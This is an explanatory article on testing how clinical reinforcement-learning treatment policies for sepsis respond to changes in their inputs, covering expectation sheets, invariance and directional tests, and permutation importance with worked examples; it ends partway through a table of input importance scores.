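# Testing how a clinical reinforcement learning policy responds to its inputs

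## What a learned treatment policy is and what input tests ask of it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions that maximize its total reward. In medicine the decisions are treatments, and the reward usually represents survival. The program learns a policy from the records of past patients. A policy is a rule that takes a patient's current measurements as inputs and recommends a drug, a dose or no treatment. Researchers have built such policies for HIV therapy, epilepsy, sedation and mechanical ventilation, but most often for sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs.

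An input test examines a finished policy without looking at its internal workings. The tester changes one measurement in a patient's record, such as blood pressure, runs the policy on the altered record, and compares the new recommendation with the original. This takes seconds, but it takes longer to decide what the comparison should show and to choose a measure that can detect it.

### The standard sepsis task

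Most sepsis policies share a set-up that the AI Clinician made popular. Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published that system in 2018 and trained it on MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital that is still the usual source of data. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, used MIMIC-III to describe 19,275 patients by 47 inputs each, with one summary value per input for every four hours of the stay. These 47 numbers make up the state, which is all the information the policy has about the patient at one decision point. They cover demographics, vital signs and laboratory results. The very similar list in Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, includes age, gender, heart rate, mean arterial pressure (MAP, the average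 blood pressure over a heartbeat), lactate (which rises when tissues run short of oxygen) and the SOFA score, a summary of organ failure in which higher means sicker. It also includes whether the patient is a readmission and how many time steps have passed.

Every four hours the policy picks an action. It chooses one of five levels of intravenous fluid and one of five levels of vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, which makes 25 possible combinations. Early studies set the levels by quartiles of the doses that clinicians had given. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, used fixed clinical boundaries instead, and for a four-hour window these come to:

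| Level | Intravenous fluid over four hours (mL) | Vasopressor (µg per kg of body weight per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 1 | under 500 | under 0.08 |
| 2 | 500 to under 1,000 | 0.08 to under 0.20 |
| 3 | 1,000 to under 2,000 | 0.20 to under 0.45 |
| 4 | 2,000 or more | 0.45 or more |

The four-hour window is conventional and coarse. Ten of the thirteen earlier sepsis studies that Sun and Tang list used only four-hour windows.

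The reward is a number that the designers assign to what happens next. Gottesman and colleagues gave a reward only at the end of the stay, positive if the patient survived and negative if the patient died. Raghu and colleagues gave +15 or −15 at the end and added small rewards along the way, which fell by 0.125 for each point of increase in SOFA and by up to 2 for a rise in lactate. A large jump in lactate could therefore lower the reward as much as a 16-point rise in SOFA. If a policy trained on such a reward turns out to be sensitive to lactate, the reward may be part of the reason.

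The return is the sum of the rewards r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on to the end of the stay, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1 so that later rewards count for less. The action value, or Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the model's estimate of the return if a patient in state s receives treatment a now and the best available treatments afterwards. Raghu and colleagues trained a neural network to produce these estimates for all the actions at once. Their policy is greedy, meaning that it recommends the action a with the highest Q(s, a) in state s. Other policies give a probability for each treatment.

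A policy's value is the average return over all patients if the policy treated them. Gottesman and colleagues give a rough way to convert mortality into value. With rewards of +100 for survival and −100 for death, a discount factor γ of 0.95, an average stay of 13 windows and a mortality of 21%, the value of the physicians' own care is about 0.95¹³ × (79 − 21), or 30.

### Why a high estimated value settles so little

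Healthcare policies are nearly always trained by offline reinforcement learning, in which the program learns from recorded care without treating anyone, because a half-trained program can't be allowed to try out vasopressor doses on people in shock. Zhao (2026) points out in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that the clinicians who gave the recorded treatments acted partly on information that the record lacks. Sicker patients got more treatment and died more often, so treatment can look harmful in the data (confounding by indication). A program can then learn to make bad recommendations, as one did when it recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients.

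Researchers have to estimate the policy's value from the same records. One family of methods, importance sampling, reweights past patients according to how well their actual care matched what the policy would have done. If the policy is greedy, a patient whose clinicians departed from it even once gets no weight. In Gottesman and colleagues' 2018 experiments, an average of 25 of the 3,855 test patients kept any weight under the learned policy. Those patients had stayed for 3.7 windows on average, compared with 13 for the whole group. With one importance sampling estimator, never giving fluid or vasopressors appeared to beat every alternative, because the only patients left in the calculation were those well enough to have needed neither.

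In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) agreed that the never-treat score was an artefact but argued that their own policy hadn't benefited from the same bias. A policy that did would mostly recommend no drugs, they wrote, whereas theirs recommended more vasopressor on average than clinicians gave. That answers the crudest version of the problem, but it doesn't show that the patients who happened to match their policy were typical. The 25 short-stay patients, who matched a different learned policy, are a reason to doubt that they were.

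Later work gives more reason to doubt value estimates. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, trained policies for drug treatment after stroke on data from 44,894 Korean patients and found an apparent gain over physicians of 0.0101 on the reward scale (p = 0.0002). The reward was based on disability at three months, which depends heavily on the stroke's initial severity. When Rhee subtracted what the patients' condition on arrival predicted, the gain shrank to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.291). Value estimates taken directly from the policy's own Q-values exceeded a more careful estimate by a factor of 5 to 131.

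*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) comes close to giving a policy's exact value. It uses a benchmark model of sepsis with 716 patient states, where software can compute survival without sampling error. The trained policy reached a survival probability of 0.8751, the highest possible in that model. Yet in 93.4% of states, the input with the most influence on its choice was the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours. Gross suspects that the policy had learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's organs. This habit doesn't reduce survival in the benchmark, but it might do considerable harm in a hospital where doctors give fluid differently.

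In *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, Ren and Liao (2026) tested two sepsis policies by raising lactate from low to moderately high, a change for which guidelines recommend more treatment. The policy with the higher estimated value (65.29 against 63.43) cut its combined dose of fluid and vasopressor by about 15%, while the other increased treatment steadily. The difference in value is modest, given standard deviations of about 1 on each figure, so it is not strong evidence for the wrong policy, but the estimates also did not reveal that policy's error.

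### Three questions about the inputs

*Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019), a short comment in *Nature Medicine*, is the best-known call for this kind of testing. Three of its authors had also built the AI Clinician. They gave readers of reinforcement learning studies three things to check: whether the program had access to every variable that influenced the clinicians, how many patients the evaluation effectively used, and whether the policy will behave as intended on future patients. On the last point, they were worried about badly specified goals. For instance, a program rewarded only for reaching a blood-pressure target may learn to reach it with harmful amounts of vasopressor. Their advice was to "interrogate RL-learned policies", and they left the method to the literature on interpretable machine learning.

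Near the end of their longer 2018 paper, Gottesman and colleagues had already briefly described what to look for. Their description can be summarized as three questions.

- Which inputs most affect the recommendation?
- When an input changes, does the recommendation move in the direction that clinical knowledge predicts?
- Does the recommendation depend on inputs that should have no bearing on it?

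A ranking of inputs by influence shows only which ones matter. Lactate could rank high for both of Ren and Liao's policies, even though one raised treatment as lactate rose and the other cut it. A directional test can tell them apart by changing lactate and recording whether the dose goes up or down. For irrelevant inputs, an invariance test checks that changing the input leaves the recommendation the same. If the recommendation shifts when only the day of the week on the record changes, that suggests the policy has learned something about staffing or record-keeping.

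Many inputs are hard to sort into those that should affect a policy and those that should not. The previous fluid dose that dominated Gross's policy is relevant, since a doctor deciding on more fluid wants to know how much the patient has just had, but its influence seems disproportionately large. No test can determine how much influence an input should have, and a tester who decides this only after seeing the results will find most of them reasonable.

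Zhao's review ranks types of evidence, placing stress tests above value estimation and below prospective studies with patients. The stress tests it lists vary the outcome definition, the patient mix and the assumptions about hidden confounding. The list doesn't include changing single inputs to a fixed policy, although this takes less effort than any of the listed tests.

"Taking lactate out" can refer to two different experiments. In an input test, the trained policy stays fixed. The tester feeds it a different lactate value, swaps values between patients, or cuts the input's connections to the network (as Gross did), all without further training. The result describes the policy that a hospital might use. The other experiment drops lactate from the data and trains a second policy. That policy may recover most of the lost information from blood acidity and bicarbonate, which move with lactate,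 and recommend much the same treatments. This would not show that the original policy ignored lactate. Sun and Tang's study used retraining, with separate policies built on windows of one, two, four and eight hours. Such experiments show how much the outcome of learning depends on design choices (a lot, in some cases), and they help find the cause of a fault that an input test has exposed.

### Measuring a changed recommendation

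There are three common ways to put a number on the change in output.

The flip rate is the share of tested patients whose recommended treatment changes. It is easy to explain and matches what a clinician would see on the screen, but it is crude when there are 25 actions. By the boundaries in the table above, a move from 490 to 510 mL of fluid is a flip, but a move from 1,050 to 1,950 mL is not. A switch from no treatment to the maximum of both drugs also counts the same as a step up of one level. When the levels are quartiles, a flip between the lower ones can be a small change in dose. Gottesman and colleagues noted in 2018 that most recorded doses were small and a few very large, so the typical doses in all but the top level were close together.

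The change in action probability is the probability of a given treatment after the input is altered minus its probability before. Testers keep the sign of this change for a directional test. For an invariance test, they average the absolute values, since otherwise increases in some patients would cancel decreases in others.

The change in dose, measured in millilitres or micrograms, suits policies that return a continuous dose, like those of Ren and Liao, who measured the effect of an irrelevant change as the straight-line distance between the old pair of doses and the new one. This distance combines the two drugs and doesn't show whether a dose rose or fell, so a directional test on vasopressors should use the vasopressor dose alone. For a policy with five dose levels, the tester must first assign a dose to each level. The top level has no upper limit, so its dose is a matter of convention.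 One reasonable choice is the median dose that clinicians gave at that level.

For a greedy policy, the choice of measure can determine whether a test detects dependence on an irrelevant input. If "no vasopressor" has a Q-value of 12.0 for a patient and "low dose" has 11.9, an irrelevant input that adds 0.2 to the low dose flips the recommendation. If the values are 12.0 and 6.0, the input could add 5 to the low dose without changing the recommendation. The flip rate would therefore detect the smaller effect but miss the larger one. The same problem arises when the policy assigns patients to clusters before choosing a treatment, as the one in the 2018 experiments did with its 750 clusters. Altering an input has no effect until it moves the patient into a different cluster, and then the whole state changes at once.

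Whether probabilities reveal more than the greedy choice depends on how they are calculated. To make their value estimates workable, Sun and Tang gave 90% of the probability to the treatment with the highest Q-value and spread the other 10% in proportion to how likely clinicians were estimated to choose each treatment. Under that formula, as long as the top treatment stays the same, any change in the probabilities comes from the model of the clinicians and is never larger than 0.1. The narrowing gap between 12.0 and 11.9 doesn't affect them. To detect input effects that don't change the greedy choice, a tester does better to look at the Q-values directly, for instance at the gap between the best treatment and the runner-up. Those gaps are in units of the model's expected reward and, given Rhee's factor of 5 to 131, should not be translated into lives.

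### An invented policy for the calculations

A policy small enough to work out by hand illustrates the difference between these measures, and later calculations also use it. It decides only whether to recommend a vasopressor, based on three inputs that are each 0 or 1.

- M is 1 if MAP is below 65 mmHg, which is true of 20% of patients.
- L is 1 if lactate is above 2 mmol/L, which is true of 50%.
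- W is 1 if the record dates from a weekend, which is true of 30%.

The two clinical thresholds come from the Sepsis-3 definition of septic shock, which Ren and Liao cite. Under that definition, despite adequate fluid, the patient needs vasopressors to keep MAP at 65 or above and has a lactate above 2. Treating the three inputs as independent keeps the arithmetic short, although in real patients low pressure and raised lactate tend to occur together.

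The policy's probability of recommending a vasopressor is

p = 0.1 + 0.5M + 0.1L + 0.2MW

and it recommends the drug whenever p is 0.5 or more. With only two options this amounts to taking the more probable one, just as a greedy policy takes the action with the highest value. The product MW equals 1 only when MAP is low and the record is from a weekend. Every possible patient fits in four rows:

| MAP below 65 | Lactate above 2 | Share of patients | p, weekday | p, weekend | Recommendation |
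|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 40% | 0.1 | 0.1 | no drug |
| no | yes | 40% | 0.2 | 0.2 | no drug |
| yes | no | 10% | 0.6 | 0.8 | vasopressor |
| yes | yes | 10% | 0.7 | 0.9 | vasopressor |

The weekend indicator W should not be in this formula. It raises the probability by 0.2, but only in patients with low MAP. It never changes a recommendation, because low MAP alone already raises p to 0.6 and nothing can raise p above 0.2 in a patient with normal MAP. An invariance test that counts flips therefore gives W a rate of exactly zero, and the policy passes. If the test measures probabilities instead, the average change over all patients is 0.04, because only a fifth of them have low MAP. That is small enough to miss, and a tester sees the full 0.2 only by looking at the low-MAP patients separately.

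Whether the fault matters depends on how the hospital uses the output. If the screen shows only "vasopressor" or "no drug", the fault is harmless for now. If it shows the probability, a doctor will see a higher probability for the vasopressor on Saturday than on Friday for the same patient. If someone later raises the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.75 to make the policy more cautious, patients with low MAP will get the vasopressor recommendation only at weekends.

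Lactate also has a flip rate of zero. Its effect on p is 0.1 in every patient, which is never enough to reach the cut-off, so flips alone can't distinguish the input that should matter from the one that shouldn't.

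## Writing down how each input should affect the treatment

In the invented policy, lactate should obviously matter and the weekend should not. Real inputs are harder to judge, so someone has to decide how each one should affect the recommendation and write that down before anyone runs a test. This is because people can find a plausible explanation for almost any response once they have seen it.

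A sympathetic reader may be able to justify a policy's response in either direction. If the policy gives less vasopressor as lactate rises, the reader can defend the caution because vasopressors narrow blood vessels and may further reduce blood flow to the tissues. The same reader could have explained a higher dose as treatment for worsening shock. Gottesman and colleagues found that their own policies recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients. They attributed this to the lack of equally sick untreated patients in the records, which led the program to favor an option clinicians rarely tried over treatments with known poor outcomes. A reader without that explanation could have taken the recommendation for restraint in patients beyond help.

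People who build models are prone to this kind of generosity. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted income from census records and a standard tool for displaying each input's influence. The researchers had planted several errors in the data. One was to replace the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, which made the predictions spike at 38. Only four of the 11 noticed it. Across these sessions and a survey of 197 more data scientists, participants leaned towards deploying models even when they had noticed something suspicious, and even when the explanations were deliberate nonsense. Experienced participants did so less. The study is evidence of the problem, but it didn't test whether having participants first write down what they expected would have helped.

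### Inputs that predict death and inputs that guide treatment

The commonest mistake in writing expectations is to assume that an input which predicts survival should also change the treatment. Two terms from the study of cause and effect help to avoid it. A confounder influences both the clinicians' choice of treatment and the outcome. An effect modifier changes how much the treatment helps or harms. In symbols, if Y(1) is a patient's outcome with the drug and Y(0) the outcome without it, the average benefit for patients with inputs x is

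τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

and an effect modifier is an input that changes τ. Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, put the practical consequence simply: good treatment rules use effect modifiers, while confounders have to be in the model to avoid bias but may be poor inputs to the rule. Some inputs are both.

An input can be necessary for training even when it is useless for choosing a treatment. For example, an invented set of records covers 1,000 patients, 30% of them from weekends as before. Doctors give the drug to 20% of patients on weekdays and 80% at weekends, and patients do worse at weekends for reasons unrelated to the drug.

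| | Patients | Survivors | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday, drug | 140 | 126 | 90% |
| Weekday, no drug | 560 | 448 | 80% |
| Weekend, drug | 240 | 144 | 60% |
| Weekend, no drug | 60 | 30 | 50% |

The drug adds 10 percentage points to survival on every day of the week. But a program trained without the day compares 270 survivors among 380 treated patients (71%) with 478 among 620 untreated ones (77%), and learns to withhold the drug. A program trained with the day estimates the benefit correctly and learns to treat everyone. The program therefore needs the weekend indicator to learn the right rule, even though the treatment it recommends is the same every day.

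The table also shows how an invariance test on raw Q-values could mislead testers. If Q-values represent the percentage chance of survival, they correctly fall from 90 and 80 on a weekday to 60 and 50 at a weekend, and the test would report a large weekend effect. But the recommendation depends on the gap between the two treatments, which stays at 10.

A designer who wants to be sure that a policy ignores the weekend can use the indicator in training and withhold it afterwards. Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020), in *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding*, studied this situation for single predictions, and Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding*, extended it to series of decisions. One of their motivating cases is socioeconomic information, which rules against discriminatory profiling may keep out of a clinical tool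 even though it influenced the recorded care. Their method uses importance sampling, with this weight for each recorded decision:

λ = π(a | x) / π_b(a | x, u)

where a is the treatment given, x the inputs the policy may use and u the withheld ones. The numerator is the new policy's probability of giving that treatment, and the denominator is the clinicians'. Only the denominator uses u.

In the invented records, u indicates whether it is the weekend. Under the rule "treat everyone", each treated weekday patient gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and each treated weekend patient gets 1/0.8 = 1.25. Weighting the survivors gives an estimated survival of (126 × 5 + 144 × 1.25)/1,000, or 81%. The same calculation gives 71% for "treat no one", which recovers the 10-point benefit. If the denominator ignores the day as well, the estimates are 71% and 77%, which repeats the original error. For a series of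 decisions, the weights are multiplied together. The method works only if the records contain every confounder and clinicians sometimes gave each treatment to each kind of patient.

Withholding an input does lower a policy's value when the input is an effect modifier. Kim and colleagues trained policies on a simulator of Alzheimer's disease with eight possible treatments, and withheld six inputs from the policy: a cognitive test score, the disease subtype and four biomarkers. They then restored the inputs one at a time. Restoring the subtype raised the policy's value by 6.05 on the simulator's scale (95% interval 5.58 to 6.53). Restoring any of the other five changed it by between −0.14 and 0.04, with intervals that included zero. In this simulator, correcting for the withheld confounders during training made little difference, so nearly all the loss came from not having the subtype when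 the policy chose a treatment.

People usually don't know which inputs are effect modifiers, so they can't give a policy only those, as that result might suggest. *Guidance on Individualized Treatment Rule Estimation in High Dimensions* (2023) therefore encourages using many inputs. But using many also carries a risk. In Kim and colleagues' simulator, the policy given only the subtype did slightly better than the one given all six inputs. They think the extra five gave the program more to estimate without improving any decision.

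### Sorting inputs into four groups

For each input and each treatment, the people writing the expectations can start from one question. With every other input held fixed, would a change in this one alter how much good or harm the treatment does? If it wouldn't, the input is clinically irrelevant to that treatment, however well it predicts death. The answers sort the inputs into four groups:

- should matter, in a known direction: clinicians agree that the input changes the treatment's benefit and agree which way the dose should move
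- should matter, in an unknown direction: they agree that it changes the benefit, but the right response depends on something the policy can't see or that medicine hasn't settled
- should not matter: they agree that it is clinically irrelevant
- disputed: they hold opposing views after discussion.

A tester can use a directional test only for inputs that should push treatment in a known direction, and an invariance test only for inputs that should not affect treatment. For other inputs, the tester can report how far the recommendation moved but not whether the change was correct. Restricting the tests in this way avoids many doubtful failures when the policy has many inputs.

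Each entry with a known direction should also give the size of the input change (e.g. lactate from 1.5 to 4), the smallest change in treatment that counts as a response, and the conditions under which the expectation holds. Otherwise, if the expectation fails, a tester can try different ranges of values or kinds of patient until it holds.

How an input should affect the treatment also depends on which treatments the policy can choose. When Gottesman and colleagues trained a policy that could decide only when to intubate, it recommended intubation noticeably more often than clinicians did. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, but intubation was the only care it could recommend. The excess disappeared when they added fluids and vasopressors to its options. A sepsis policy limited to fluids and vasopressors has the same problem with low oxygen, because it cannot choose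 the main treatments, oxygen or a ventilator.

### The expectations for a sepsis policy

Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, trained a sepsis policy on hourly records of 7,501 patients from MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III. The policy's 46 inputs are much like those of the earlier studies, and include weight, a score for other illnesses and whether the patient is on a ventilator. They do not include ethnicity, past doses or the time of day.

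The firmest expectations come from the Surviving Sepsis Campaign's international guideline, the usual reference for sepsis care. Its 2021 edition strongly recommends an initial MAP target of 65 mmHg for patients in septic shock on vasopressors. It suggests, less strongly, guiding treatment to lower a raised lactate, and giving at least 30 mL of fluid per kg of body weight within the first three hours when tissues are short of blood flow. An expectation sheet should record the strength of each recommendation, since breaking a strong one needs more justification. It should also record the guideline's edition, and testers need to check these thresholds against the edition in force.

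The table sorts ten of the 46 inputs into the four groups, based on the guideline's recommendations and general clinical reasoning. It is a first draft for a hospital's own clinicians to correct.

| Input and change | Group | Expected response | Clinical ground | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP falls from 70 to 55 mmHg | known direction | more vasopressor | guideline target of 65 | initial fluid already given; same current vasopressor dose |
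| Lactate rises from 1.5 to 4 mmol/L | known direction | more fluid, vasopressor or both | guideline suggests treating to lower it | no other cause, such as liver failure or a seizure; no fluid overload |
| Urine output falls by half | known direction | more fluid, vasopressor or both | kidneys may be short of blood flow | early shock; no dialysis or established kidney failure |
| Weight rises from 60 to 100 kg | known direction | more fluid in mL | guideline doses fluid by weight | first three hours; patient not obese |
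| Heart rate rises | unknown direction | none stated | shock, fever, pain and some vasopressors all raise it | report size only |
| Oxygen saturation falls | unknown direction | none stated | fluid in the lungs argues against more fluid, shock for it | report size only |
| Creatinine rises | unknown direction | none stated | kidneys may need more blood flow or be unable to clear fluid | report size only |
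| Age rises | unknown direction | none stated | stiff arteries may need more pressure, weak hearts less fluid | report size only |
| Gender changes | disputed | no change, by default | no separate dosing rules for men and women | same weight and kidney function |
| Readmission changes | disputed | no change, by default | may stand for frailty or recent treatment | same score for other illnesses |

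None of the 46 inputs is one that clearly should not affect treatment, because the list already leaves out dates, times and record numbers. Invariance tests on this policy would have to rely on gender and readmission, and if changing either one changed the recommended treatment, people would disagree about whether the policy had failed.

Taking expectations from the reward function makes the test circular. Xu and colleagues had a language model write their reward functions, and the sample they print for sepsis scores MAP highest at 75 mmHg. Raising MAP from 65 to 75 increases that part of the score from 0.86 to 1. A policy that gives more vasopressor at a MAP of 68 may be doing what this reward encourages, and it would pass a test based on the reward even though the patient has already reached the guideline's target.

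### Hard cases

Past treatment is both a confounder and an effect modifier. A patient who has already had several litres of fluid is less likely to receive more, more likely to do badly, and less likely to benefit from another litre. Lu and colleagues trained sepsis policies with and without the cumulative doses given so far. Leaving them out raised the average recommended vasopressor dose by a factor of 1.6 to 1.8 and the fluid dose by 1.7 to 3.1. In their main model, the policy without treatment history recommended a vasopressor at every time step, whereas clinicians gave none at 84% of them. They attribute this to heavy treatment looking safer in the records when the program has no information about earlier doses. Because the study retrained the policy, it shows only why treatment history belongs in the state. A finished policy should recommend less fluid when the patient has already had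 more, other things being equal. How to summarise past treatment is a separate choice, since the last dose and the running total can imply different recommendations.

The expectation for MAP is harder to test on Xu and colleagues' policy because their list of inputs has no past doses. A MAP of 70 is reassuring in a patient on no vasopressor and worrying in one on a high dose. The SOFA score gives the policy some information about the dose, since its points for circulation depend partly on it, but the score combines these with points for five other organ systems. A missing input that clinicians consider essential should go on the sheet as a separate finding.

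Body weight belongs in different groups for fluid and vasopressors. At 30 mL/kg, a 60 kg patient needs 1,800 mL and a 100 kg patient needs 3,000 mL, which are different fluid levels under Sun and Tang's boundaries. Sun and Tang's vasopressor levels are already in micrograms per kg, so weight should not change the vasopressor level. Clinicians disagree about whether to dose fluid by actual or ideal weight in obese patients, so the effect of weight on fluid should be recorded as disputed for those patients.

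Any expected effect of sex or ethnicity on treatment needs a stated mechanism. For example, men tend to have more muscle and therefore more creatinine, so the same creatinine value can reflect different kidney function in a man and a woman. Pulse oximeters tend to overestimate oxygen saturation in patients with darker skin. In both cases, the attribute helps to interpret a measurement, and a better measurement would make it unnecessary. If nobody can name such a mechanism, the expectation should be no change in treatment. Lu and colleagues included ethnicity but not sex among their inputs, while Xu and colleagues included sex but not ethnicity. If an attribute influenced who got treated, it is still needed in training even when it is removed from the policy.

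Readmission stands in for other things that might affect the right vasopressor dose, such as frailty or a weak heart, but has no direct effect on how the drug works. Clinicians can identify which of these things the other inputs don't already cover. If heart failure is missing, the designers should add it to the inputs, and can then move readmission to the group of inputs that should not affect the treatment.

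The time of day and whether it is a weekend are irrelevant to physiology, but they may have some relevance to treatment. High vasopressor doses need close monitoring, so they may be less safe at night on a ward with fewer nurses. A hospital that wants its policy to account for this should use the number of patients per nurse as an input. With a weekend indicator, the policy would apply one hospital's staffing pattern at another. By default, then, clock time should not affect the recommended treatment. Time since sepsis began should, because the guideline recommends giving the initial fluid within the first three hours.

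Whether someone ordered a test is the most awkward case. Doctors order lactate when they are worried, so the order can predict the outcome before the result arrives. One view is that this worry is legitimate evidence about the patient. The objection is that the policy would then return the doctor's suspicion as advice, and would go wrong if the hospital made the test routine. The input is disputed for now, although most clinicians could probably agree that the order should not affect the treatment once the result is known. Ordering a test can also affect the reward. Xu and colleagues' sample reward function gives less weight to old results, so a recent normal lactate receives a higher reward than an older one of the same value.

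### Who decides, and how to record disagreement

Statistics can't show that a list of inputs contains every confounder, so Gottesman and colleagues advise asking expert clinicians whether the state seems reasonable for the decision or lacks something important. The same clinicians should write down how they expect each input to affect the treatment. For a sepsis policy, the group should include several intensive-care doctors, a nurse and a pharmacist, none of whom have seen any of the policy's recommendations. The developers should be there to explain how each input was made, for instance that the program carries old laboratory values forward, but they shouldn't vote.

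Xu and colleagues chose the inputs for their reward differently. A language model picked the critical inputs in repeated runs, they kept those that passed a 60% threshold, and clinicians then checked the choices and the model's reasons. They describe this as simulating the votes of several clinicians. But repeated runs of one model share blind spots, and a doctor who reads a fluent reason first is more likely to agree with it. If a language model is used to help with an expectation sheet, it would do less harm checking for omissions after the clinicians have written theirs.

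Each clinician should sort the inputs alone before the group discusses them, and the sheet should keep both the first and final votes. Many disagreements are about a particular range of values or type of patient. For example, six doctors may all expect more vasopressor when MAP falls below 65, while two of them also want more at 70 in patients with long-standing high blood pressure. The sheet should then have one entry for MAP below 65, marked as having a known direction, and another for MAP above 65, marked as disputed, with both positions and their reasons. A majority vote would hide the dispute, and the policy could then fail a test on a question that clinicians disagree about.

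For a disputed entry, the tester reports which position the policy's behaviour fits, and the hospital can decide whether to use a policy that behaves that way. The four hazard scenarios for the AI Clinician, which come up again under directional tests, are undisputed expectations. Once testing starts, nobody should overwrite an entry. If a result persuades the clinicians that they were wrong, they can add a dated correction with the reason, but the original prediction still counts as failed.

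## Ranking the inputs by shuffling their values

After writing down the expectations, a tester can start on the first of the three questions, which is which inputs most affect the recommendation. The usual way to rank them is permutation importance. The tester shuffles one input's values among the patients, runs the policy again and measures how much the output changes. If the policy doesn't use an input, shuffling it doesn't change the output.

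The method comes from prediction models, where an input's score is the accuracy the model loses when that input's values are shuffled. A policy's accuracy can't be measured this way because nobody knows the right treatment for each patient in the records. Testers instead compare the policy's outputs before and after shuffling.

### The procedure

1. Run the policy on the test patients and save its outputs.
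2. Shuffle one input's values among the patients, leaving every other input alone.
3. Run the same policy again, without retraining, and record how far each patient's output moved.
4. Average the sizes of these changes, ignoring their signs.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with fresh shuffles, perhaps 50 times, and report the mean and the spread.
6. Restore the input and move on to the next one.

As a formula, the importance of input j is

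Iⱼ = average of |p(xᵢ) − p(xᵢ′)|

where xᵢ is patient i's real record, xᵢ′ is the same record with a shuffled value of input j, and p is the output under test. The average runs over all patients and all shuffles.

The scores for the invented policy, p = 0.1 + 0.5M + 0.1L + 0.2MW, can be calculated by hand. Since 20% of patients have low MAP, shuffling M changes a patient's value with probability 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. That change moves p by 0.5 on a weekday and 0.7 on a weekend, or 0.56 on average, so M's score is 0.32 × 0.56 = 0.179. Shuffling lactate changes its value in half of the patients and always moves p by 0.1 when it does, so L's score is 0.050. Shuffling the weekend indicator changes its value in 42% of patients, but this moves p only in the 20% of them with low MAP, and by 0.2, so W's score is 0.42 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.017.

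The earlier invariance test gave the weekend indicator an average effect of 0.04 because the tester switched it in every patient, whereas shuffling leaves it unchanged for 58% of patients. An input that rarely varies therefore scores low even if the policy reacts strongly to it. For example, if only 1% of patients have a condition, shuffling changes the entry for about 2% of them.

Chance also affects the score. With 100 test patients, a single shuffle of W typically gives a score between 0.013 and 0.021. Averaging over 50 shuffles removes most of this noise, but the result still depends on which 100 patients are in the test set. To measure this variation, the tester can resample the patients and repeat the whole calculation. The resampling uses whole patients rather than single time windows because windows from the same stay resemble each other.

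If a policy always gives the same output for the same record, an input it doesn't use scores exactly zero. Any other score proves that the policy responds to the input for at least some records, although noise can still affect the size and order of the scores. A nonzero score based on lost accuracy doesn't prove that an input is useful, because shuffling a useless input can slightly raise or lower a model's accuracy by chance.

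### What the average hides

The invented policy's scores rank blood pressure first, lactate second and the weekend a distant third, which looks reassuring. The scores look worse when the tester splits the patients by MAP but still draws the shuffled values from the whole group.

| Input | All patients | MAP below 65 | MAP 65 or above | Flip rate, all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M (low MAP) | 0.179 | 0.448 | 0.112 | 32% |
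| L (raised lactate) | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0% |
| W (weekend) | 0.017 | 0.084 | 0 | 0% |

Among patients with low MAP, the weekend has more influence than lactate. These are also the patients most likely to need a vasopressor.

A tester can plan some subgroups in advance, such as patients with low MAP or those already on a vasopressor, but may not think of the one that matters, so it helps to look at the whole distribution of changes. Shuffling W moves p by 0.2 in 8.4% of patients and has no effect in the rest, while shuffling L moves p by 0.1 in half of them. If the tester reports the 95th percentile of the changes, W scores 0.2 and L scores 0.1, which reverses their ranking by average change. The tester can then check what the affected patients have in common. Gross's study of the benchmark sepsis model avoided averaging in another way, by finding the most influential input in each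 patient state and counting how often each input ranked first.

The average also depends on the hospital's patients. In a unit where half of the patients have low MAP, W would score 0.042 under the same policy, almost the same as lactate. A ranking should therefore include a description of the patients used to compute it.

### Choosing which output to measure

After shuffling an input's values, testers can measure how often the recommended action flips, or how much the action probabilities, doses or Q-values change, and the choice of measure may completely change the ranking. Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2021) used Q-values in *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control*. They trained a sepsis policy on hourly records of 18,472 patients from MIMIC-III, with nine possible actions that combine three levels of fluid with three of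 vasopressor. The policy's 41 inputs include ordinary measurements, a ten-number summary of each patient's laboratory history, and quantities estimated from blood pressure and heart rate with a simple model of the circulation. To score each input's importance, they shuffled its values, kept the other inputs fixed, and calculated the mean absolute change in the Q-values over all states and actions.

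The ten highest scores are below. The last column lists some closely related inputs that kept their original values during each shuffle.

| Input | Score | Related inputs left in place |
|---|---|---|
| Nervous-system part of SOFA | 0.664 | total SOFA |
| Blood urea nitrogen | 0.462 | creatinine, kidney part of SOFA |
| Total SOFA | 0.418 | four of its organ scores |
| Heart rate | 0.363 | inferred circulation values |
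| Haemoglobin | 0.264 | haematocrit |
| Third number of the laboratory summary | 0.254 | the laboratory values themselves |
| Resistance of the blood vessels (inferred) | 0.227 | all three blood pressures |
| Blood pumped per heartbeat (inferred) | 0.225 | all three blood pressures |
| Mean blood pressure | 0.225 | systolic and diastolic pressure |
| Anion gap | 0.214 | sodium, chloride, bicarbonate |

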